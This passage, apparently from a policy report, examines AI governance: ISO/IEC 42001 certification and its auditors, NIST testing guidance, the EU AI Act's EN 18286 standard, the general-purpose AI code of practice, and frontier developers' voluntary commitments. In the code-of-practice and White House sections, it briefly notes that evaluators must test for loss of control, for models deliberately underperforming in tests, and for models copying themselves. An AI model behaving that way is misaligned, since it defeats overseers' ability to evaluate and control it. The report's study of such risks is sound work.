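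The problem is clearer with Bedrock, because other companies developed many of its models. A certificate for AWS covers how Amazon manages the service. It gives little indication of whether a particular model would deceive its users or help someone write malicious software, so finding out requires testing the model.

Auditors may not have access to the model's inner workings. Under the NABCB rules, the certifying body asks the company before the audit whether it will withhold sensitive information, such as source code or raw data. The audit can go ahead without it if the certifying body thinks it can still judge the management system adequately. This is reasonable for an audit of management, but it would seriously limit an evaluation of a model.

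The rules also require each certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified. Companies still have an incentive to claim more than the certificate shows. According to an announcement carried by MarTech Series, the certificate of the advertising measurement company IAS demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". IAS was describing its own conduct rather than labelling a product, so it may not have broken the rule. But the certificate shows that IAS has a system for managing AI risks, which does not guarantee that it uses AI safely.

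*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, because the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

### Rules for the certifying bodies

When AWS received its certificate, there was no published international standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems. ISO and IEC published one in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. It adds to the general audit rules, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifying bodies are competent.

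Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's work related to AI, at least 24 hours of relevant training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. Each auditor must have some knowledge of AI, but the team can share the more specialised knowledge. These requirements should keep out a quality-management auditor who has never worked with AI. One year of AI work is probably enough to follow a test report for a speech service. It is much less likely to be enough to judge whether a developer has properly tested an advanced model for dangerous capabilities, because how to test for them is itself a research problem.

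The standard also limits conflicts of interest. A certifying body may not advise its certification clients on AI, information security or risk management, or carry out their internal audits under another name. It must have insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. It must also follow set rules for calculating how long an audit should take, so it can't easily win business by offering a much shorter one. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as with older ISO certificates.

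Experienced auditors are scarce in such a new field, so the standard has a transition period. A team leader normally needs to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three ISO 27001 audits are enough. During that period, the person leading an AI audit may have gained most of their experience in information security.

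NABCB had added the new requirements to its checklist by April 2026, so at least one accreditation body is using them. A certificate issued under ISO/IEC 42006 should be more reliable than one from 2024, but it is too early to know whether auditors have become stricter.

### How many organisations follow them

There is no good estimate of how many organisations use the NIST framework, because NIST issues no certificates and companies don't have to register. A survey could ask companies whether they use it, but "use" might mean anything from one item to all 72, and companies would have the same reason as doctors to overstate what they do. An informative survey would ask about particular items, such as whether someone outside the development team had assessed the company's most important AI system in the past year.

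Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 should be easier to count, but ISO's annual survey has included the standard only since the 2025 edition, so the figures can't yet show a trend. *LAAF* (August 2026), a paper proposing a way to assign responsibility for AI applications, described the evidence of adoption as still "thin", because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

Accreditation announcements show how young the market is. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that MHM Advisory was Canada's first accredited certifying body for ISO/IEC 42001. A year later, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifying bodies for the standard, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026). These numbers are weak evidence of how many companies have certificates,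 because one large certifying body can serve clients in many countries. BSI, a British certifier with both British and Dutch accreditation, lists the United States, China and Japan among the markets for its service. BSI also describes the market as becoming crowded, which may be true, but it said so while explaining why customers should prefer a certifier with its credentials.

Besides AWS and IAS, AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists as certificate holders Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable AI models, IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. The handbook should be treated with caution, because it describes Anthropic's January 2025 certificate as the first, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier. These examples show that some leading AI companies think the certificate is worth having, but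 not what share of AI companies have it, because companies usually announce that they have passed an audit but don't announce that they have never applied.

Organisations that apply the standard without certification, or only plan to get certified, should be counted separately from certified ones. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the British logistics company TVS SCS UK built an AI management system around an assistant for its staff. The company set up monitoring and planned regular interviews with users. One of its measures is the number of messages staff send, which shows how much they use the assistant but not whether its answers are right. Building such a system takes real work, but unless an auditor has examined it, outsiders have only the company's word that it meets the standard. A company that only plans to get certified may never do so. Certifiers and consultants profit from the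 impression that everyone else is about to get certified, so their forecasts deserve particular scepticism.

Even if ISO/IEC 42001 certification grew rapidly, most organisations using AI would remain uncertified for years. The Estonian standards body EVS reports in its guide *ISO/IEC 42001* that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. ISO 27001 had fewer than 100,000 certificates worldwide at the end of 2024, almost two decades after it appeared. That many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would probably cover only a small minority of the organisations using AI. This may not matter much if the certified organisations include the companies that supply AI to the others.

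### Why organisations adopt them

A company certified to ISO 27001, the information security standard, can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 much more easily. It already has procedures for assessing risks, keeping records, auditing itself and reporting to senior managers, and can extend them to AI. TVS SCS UK began by comparing the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with those of its existing management systems. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) claims that a company with an information security management system can add one for AI "with minimal effort". This is probably true of the paperwork, but testing an AI system for bias or tracking its accuracy is new work, and an information security team may not know how to do it.

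Auditors can also examine both systems in one visit, which lowers the cost. BSI, a certifier, markets ISO/IEC 42001 as a sign of "leadership in responsible AI" to companies that hold ISO 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will therefore probably spread first among companies that are used to ISO audits, which are not necessarily the companies with the riskiest AI.

Customers give companies another reason to seek certification. A bank that wants to buy an AI service may send the supplier a long questionnaire about how it tests its models, protects data and handles incidents. A supplier with 200 such customers would have to answer much the same questions 200 times. If customers accept a certificate in place of some of the answers, it can pay for itself quickly. AWS presents its audit mainly as a way to assure customers. Government agencies and large companies could have a stronger effect by making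 the certificate a condition of their contracts, much as Procter & Gamble did for market research firms.

Some American states have used the law to encourage adoption. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, contained a comparable defence that named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Such defences give a company's lawyers a reason to care about a voluntary document, as liability did for anaesthetists, but they matter only to companies that think the state may take action against them. Courts would also have to decide what counts as substantial compliance when users can choose which parts of a document to apply. Until they do, a cautious company's best protection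 may be thorough records, which it can produce without testing its AI especially well.

These incentives mostly reward an organisation for showing that it has a process. The organisation has a direct reason to test well only when a customer or court examines the test results.

### Guidance on how to test

NIST has begun to fill in the detail that the framework leaves out. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. In an automated benchmark, software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of the test, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and describes the practices as preliminary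 and voluntary. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot serve every evaluation purpose, and plans guidance on other methods.

A related document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with statistics. Suppose that one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 83%. The usual margin of error for the first score is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

The first model's true score could plausibly be between about 74% and 86%, so the three-point lead means little on its own. NIST tried a more elaborate statistical method on results from 22 advanced models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured this uncertainty more precisely. If the people who publish benchmark scores use the method, it should stop some buyers from choosing a product because of a meaningless difference.

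Average scores can also hide unreliable behaviour, especially in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time will succeed five times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.70⁵), if its attempts are independent. A company that needs the task done correctly every day would care more about the second figure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the submitting researchers' work on the reliability of agents.

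NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published an evaluation guide in July 2026 that refers readers to the draft of NIST AI 800-2 for more detail on testing agents. This is early evidence that specialists in AI testing consider the draft useful, but it doesn't show that companies have changed how they test.

NIST is also starting to test models itself. Its new AITE programme evaluates models on data that their developers have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Public benchmarks have a serious weakness, because developers can train a model on the answers, and secret test data prevents this. A programme like AITE could give buyers an outside measurement of how a particular model performs, which neither a certificate nor the framework provides.

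ISO and IEC also publish documents on testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, explains how to measure the performance of classifiers, such as a program that sorts scans into normal and abnormal. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI testing more broadly, and some parts are still in preparation. It is difficult to tell how many companies use these documents, because companies can follow them without getting a certificate or announcing it. In ISO/IEC 42006, the list of what audit teams should know includes standards on risk, impact assessment, data quality and bias, but not TS 4213. Requiring auditors to know the testing documents could have encouraged companies to use them.

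### Guidance on how to monitor

NIST's work on monitoring is at an earlier stage. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, collects problems and open questions but does not recommend particular practices. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

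For the insurer's chatbot, the second kind is easy because software can record all downtime. The first is harder because someone has to read a sample of conversations and check whether the answers were right. The last may be more than any single company can do. An organisation that reports that it "monitors its AI" could be doing only the second kind.

Rao and colleagues found that experts had not agreed on who should monitor a system, how often, or how much of the monitoring software can do without human review. Companies also share little information about incidents and the components of their models. If the insurer buys its chatbot from a supplier that built it on another company's model, all three may lack the information to explain a sudden rise in wrong answers.

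These gaps also affect ISO/IEC 42001 audits. An auditor can fault the insurer for having no monitoring plan or for ignoring the one it has. But if the plan is to read 20 conversations a year, the auditor has no agreed minimum to compare it with.

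## European AI standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a legal reason to follow certain voluntary standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has approved for the Act, regulators must presume it meets the matching legal requirements. The first of these standards, on quality management, took more than three years to gain this status. Most of the others are still unfinished, which is partly why the EU has postponed the requirements they support until December 2027 at the earliest. A code of practice for general-purpose AI models took less than a year to write. Most of the leading American and European developers have signed it, but outsiders can see little of what they do to comply.

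### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have usually set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For example, a program that ranks job applicants must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives neither a figure nor a test method, so companies need to find these elsewhere.

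The European Commission describes how a harmonised standard, a European standard written at its request to support a law, can provide this:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries.
2. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text.
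3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. JTC 21 revises the draft, the national bodies normally vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

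Only the last step has a legal effect. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. If a regulator thinks the hiring program breaks one of those requirements, the regulator has to prove it. Without the presumption, the company would have to prove that the program complies. The regulator may still succeed. National governments and the European Parliament can also object to the standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

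A company may comply without following the standard, but it must then describe its own solution in the technical documentation and show that it meets each requirement of the Act. For most high-risk systems the company still does the assessment itself, but a provider of biometric identification software that hasn't fully applied the relevant standards must bring in an outside assessor, called a notified body. Similarly, nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the EU cited a cybersecurity standard in 2025, according to Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards. Harmonised standards are voluntary in law, but most companies will probably find them the cheapest way to comply.

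### EN 18286 from draft to citation

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and an approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*). According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

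Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, confirms that this was the first standard the Commission had cited for the AI Act, and that companies using it are presumed to comply with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything", because Article 17 is about how a company manages its work. The maker of the hiring program can now use the standard to show that it has a proper quality system, but it still has to find its own way to show that the program is accurate enough and was trained on suitable data.

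The Commission decided that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall aim, although accepting it could have saved time. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to itself, such as lost customers, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft of EN 18286 therefore defines quality as compliance with the law and leaves out customers' expectations, which ISO 9001 includes.

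### What it requires on testing and monitoring

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft *prEN 18286* (2025) would require a company to write a test plan before selling a system, though the final text may differ in detail. The plan must account for the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, set limits for an acceptable result, and describe the test conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the test. The company decides how often to test again and must keep written evidence of the results.

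Suppose the maker of the hiring program tests it on 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. Before the test, the maker decides that the program must shortlist at least 85% of the suitable applicants, and that the rates for suitable men and women may differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The program shortlists 88% of the suitable men and 86% of the suitable women, so it passes.

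Monitoring must start when the system goes on the market and continue until nobody uses it. The draft requires an "active and systematic" approach, so the company has to gather information from users, logs and the people the system affects, rather than just wait for complaints. It must also define in advance what would count as a breach, such as a single serious event or a gradual fall in performance. If the gap between men and women widened to 7 points after a year, the company would have to find the cause, correct it and check whether its other products had the same fault.

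But the company may not be able to see this gap, because the employers who bought the program hold the data. Under the draft, the company should then include any monitoring needed to reduce risk in the instructions for use. The Act requires employers to follow those instructions, but a busy personnel department may follow them carelessly or not at all. Hospitals that buy AI seem less likely to test it than hospitals that build their own, and the same may well be true of employers.

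The draft also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Companies have two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, 10 if someone has died, and 15 in other cases. They must report once they find at least a reasonably plausible link between the system and the harm, and can send an incomplete report first.

These rules are stricter than those of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company omit a control if it explains why. But the company still chooses most of the numbers. A competitor could accept a gap of 8 points between men and women, and EN 18286 contains no figure that an auditor could cite to show this was too lenient. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements in harmonised standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A quality management standard for every kind of high-risk AI can hardly meet that test on accuracy, so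 any firmer limits will have to come from the unfinished standards.

### The other requested standards

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. JTC 21 is covering several of them together. Three more drafts reached public enquiry in May 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Public enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 10 May to 9 July 2026 in Finland; 11 September to 11 November 2026 in Germany |
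| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 May to 14 July 2026 in Lithuania |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | From 28 May 2026 |

The dates come from the Finnish, German and Lithuanian standards bodies and, for logging, from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). iTeh also lists a due date of 12 February 2025 for the logging draft, so it reached this stage more than 15 months late. The later German enquiry, listed by DIN (2026), covers a version of the risk management draft in German and English.

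JTC 21 was still drafting the standards on datasets and on accuracy and robustness at the end of 2025. The accuracy standard could do the most for AI evaluation, because companies would use it to find agreed ways to measure performance.

EN 18286 took legal effect about eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. At the same pace, the drafts in the table would gain a presumption of conformity in about May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. That would be enough time for a company that had prepared from the draft, but tight for one that waited for the final text.

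### Why the standards were late

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request replaced it in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on JTC 21's work. EN 18286 met the second deadline, but the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging did not.

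Part of the trouble was that JTC 21 began work before the AI Act was finished; the EU published it in July 2024. The presentation also mentions the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission requested standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. Anaesthetists' 1986 monitoring standards, by contrast, mostly codified existing practice.

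European standards are often late, even for familiar products. Smith notes that the revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and suggests that AI might be harder to standardize than cement.

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards took three exceptional steps to speed up the work. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October they asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the second vote if the public enquiry was positive.

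These shortcuts had drawbacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if a standard skips the second vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A consumer group that found a serious gap in a draft could therefore see the text published unchanged, and companies could gain a presumption of conformity from it unless the Commission objected to the gap. Using a small drafting group also favours people who can attend many meetings, usually because an employer pays for their time.

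In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He regards these as a genuine conflict between speed and the need for technical quality and broad agreement. CEN and CENELEC reply that the time-saving measures are temporary, the ordinary working groups still see each draft, and everyone can comment during the enquiry. EN 18286 seems to have had its second vote anyway. The measures will matter more for the later drafts, which have less time left before companies need them.

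### The complaint about industry influence

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't see whom the experts involved represent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

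The complaint relied on Court of Justice rulings that harmonised standards are part of EU law once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a private committee is in effect writing law, citizens have a stronger claim to know who sits on it than if it were writing an ordinary industry standard.

The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity and that the Commission has no list of the experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that a draft isn't part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no overriding right to the working papers. This position is legally coherent, but it keeps the papers closed during the only period when outsiders could use them to influence the text.

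The Commission thought it reasonable for companies to have a central role, because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is only weak evidence against the complaint about industry influence. A consultant may count as independent while working for a large technology company, and the campaigners wanted consultants to disclose such work. A count of experts also doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts.

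Other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the trade unions lead a task group on including more kinds of participants. The consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives these three groups and an environmental one a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part, and large technology companies can easily spend more.

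The European Ombudsman considered that important issues remained, particularly the lack of public access to agendas and minutes. Industry influence doesn't necessarily weaken a standard, but without the minutes, outsiders can't tell whether JTC 21 dropped a strict requirement because it was impractical or because a company disliked it.

### The postponement of high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for safety components, a delay of 12 months.

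The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their enforcement bodies. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the Commission originally proposed that the duties apply only once standards and other support were available. That would have given companies on the drafting committee a reason to work slowly, since they could have put off their own regulation by failing to agree. There is no evidence that any company did this, and the fixed dates in the final law largely remove the incentive.

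The postponement may also exempt many systems permanently. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was in service before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases its hiring program in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could avoid the duties that would apply to the same program released a month later.

If the standards are late again, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. In the meantime it could issue guidance. Companies might find this useful, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

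### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard could have been ready by then, so the Act provided for a voluntary code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and other participants could comment. The first meeting took place in September 2024, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after its legal deadline. The Commission endorsed it three weeks later.

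The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Only a few companies train models that large.

These developers must assess four risks in particular: that a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it helps them carry out cyberattacks, that humans lose control of it, and that it manipulates people on a large scale. Their testing methods must be at least state of the art. To test for hacking ability, for example, a developer has to draw out what the model can do, as a capable criminal would, perhaps by giving it hacking tools and many attempts. Asking the model to break into a server and recording that it refused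 isn't enough. The developer also has to allow for the possibility that the model deliberately performs badly in tests.

The developer must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

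The developer writes a report describing the tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It normally sends this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

After release, the developer must keep checking whether the risks have become unacceptable, for example by collecting reports from users, paying people to find faults or searching public forums for misuse. It must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because a test of the public version may show only that the safeguards work.

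The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, much like those in EN 18286. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

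The Code lets each developer define its own levels of dangerous capability and decide which are acceptable, so there is no common limit on risk. Two companies could find that their models give equally good advice on making a virus more infectious, and one might release its model while the other held back. However, the AI Office receives both companies' reports and can ask the one that released its model to justify the decision.

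### Who signed, and whether they comply

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, showed how far developers were willing to commit themselves:

- In full: 26 companies signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- In part: xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and criticised the copyright rules as overreach.
- Not at all: Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, was on the list.

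Most of the leading American and European developers accepted the safety chapter within weeks of publication. The total of 26 signatories is a poor measure of the chapter's uptake, because most of them are small companies whose models it doesn't cover.

Developers had good reason to sign the Code. Under the Act, a signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, whereas a developer that hasn't signed must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta, which didn't sign, has the same legal duties as Google, which did, but must work out for itself how to prove compliance. Signing doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide.

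For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone, and it promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Code if they needed time to implement all of it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Little is publicly known about how well signatories have complied since then. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office in confidence and have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The inspections of American nuclear plants are also confidential, and they probably work because executives fear the judgment of the inspectors, the regulator and their peers. The Code could work the same way if the AI Office reads the reports closely and developers believe it will act on them. It would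 help if the Office published how many reports and incident notices it had received, and how many models had been tested externally.

### The standard and the code compared

| | EN 18286 | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | About 41 months from first request to citation | About 10 months from first meeting to endorsement |
| Authors | JTC 21, with votes by national standards bodies | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
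| Limits on test results | The company sets them for each system | The developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk |
| Legal benefit | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Uptake so far | No figures yet | Most leading American and European developers |

The difference in speed is somewhat exaggerated, because JTC 21 started more than a year before the AI Act was final. Measured only from the Act's publication, EN 18286 still took 27 months, more than twice as long as the Code. The main reason is probably that the Code's drafters could listen to objections and then decide for themselves, while JTC 21 had to find wording that hundreds of experts and most national bodies would accept.

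Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about industry's involvement in drafting the Code, because the large developers had separate workshops with the authors. But the authors' names were public, and anyone could compare successive drafts to see which requirements had become weaker.

Neither document sets a threshold for what test result is good enough, but the Code normally requires outside evaluators, while the draft of EN 18286 allows a company to do all its own tests. This is partly because the standard has to suit a firm with ten employees as well as one with 100,000, while the Code's safety chapter covers only companies that can afford to train very large models.

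It is too early to compare uptake of EN 18286 and the Code fairly. Developers had to decide about the Code just as their duties were starting, while companies have little reason to hurry with EN 18286 because the duty it supports doesn't apply until December 2027. The high-risk duties will also apply to far more companies, many of which have never employed anyone to test AI. Whereas signing the Code took one decision by each developer's management, the quality system EN 18286 covers requires continuing work from people throughout the company.

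## Frontier AI developers: voluntary commitments, outside evaluators and audit laws

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, most of them have promised several times to test those models and let outsiders check the results, for example in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A study of an earlier set of promises, made to the White House, found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had agreed to do. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though the companies still choose the evaluators and keep some control over what the evaluators publish.

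### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. The White House set no penalties and created no procedure for checking compliance.

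The scope of the commitments was also debatable. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without having any models that the commitments covered. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, were whether the company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all the risks on the White House's list. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator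 pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. The averages for each commitment varied more than the overall figure suggests:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
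| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score for watermarking is inflated, because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and received the points anyway. The companies earned 256 points in total, of which 59 came from the 64 available for watermarking. Without those, the average falls to 47%:

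(256 − 59) ÷ (480 − 64) ≈ 0.47

Still, the eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them sit on the steering committee of a coalition that publishes a technical standard for labelling the origin of images and other media. Watermarking was unusual in having a detailed standard that companies could follow, which probably helped. But several of the companies helped develop that standard, so it was unlikely to require anything they found very difficult.

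All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which help to sell the product, but only five reported safety evaluations. Seven had published evidence of red-teaming by their own staff, and eight had published evidence of red-teaming by outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered the full list of risks, which included biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves.

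The companies' average score was lowest for the security of model weights, at either 17% or 23%. The study reports both figures because it counts the software company Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators in one place and all three in another. Companies have a better reason to withhold details of their security than the results of safety tests, because security details might help a thief, while test results can reassure customers. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

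None of the eight commitments was mainly about monitoring a model after its release. The closest was the promise to reward outsiders who report faults, and half the companies scored zero on it. Even the companies' promises, then, covered evaluation more than monitoring.

### The limits of public documents

A score of zero means the researchers found no evidence, but the company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish. The scores therefore probably understate what companies did, especially on security.

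Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because the company worked with a child-protection organisation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many indicators were also hard to judge, and the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 scores, or about seven per company. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one indicator, worth 3.3 percentage points, so it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises better.

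A bigger problem is that the study has no scores from before the commitments. A company that was already red-teaming in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise to the White House. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

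The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The association publishes technical reports partly to help members keep such commitments, so its guidance may have raised their scores. But all six had signed in the first round, and they include some of the world's richest companies. The only other company in that round, the start-up Inflection, scored 37%. Sixteen companies are too few to separate the effect of the association's guidance from the effects of money and early interest.

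Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already does roughly this on a web page. Such pages make evidence easier to find, but outsiders still have to check it. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people who report faults in its products, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

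### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and China's Zhipu.

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic claims that its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, was the first such framework. Other developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also published frameworks. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the promises of more than 16 developers to follow such frameworks, but argued that governments should enforce transparency about them.

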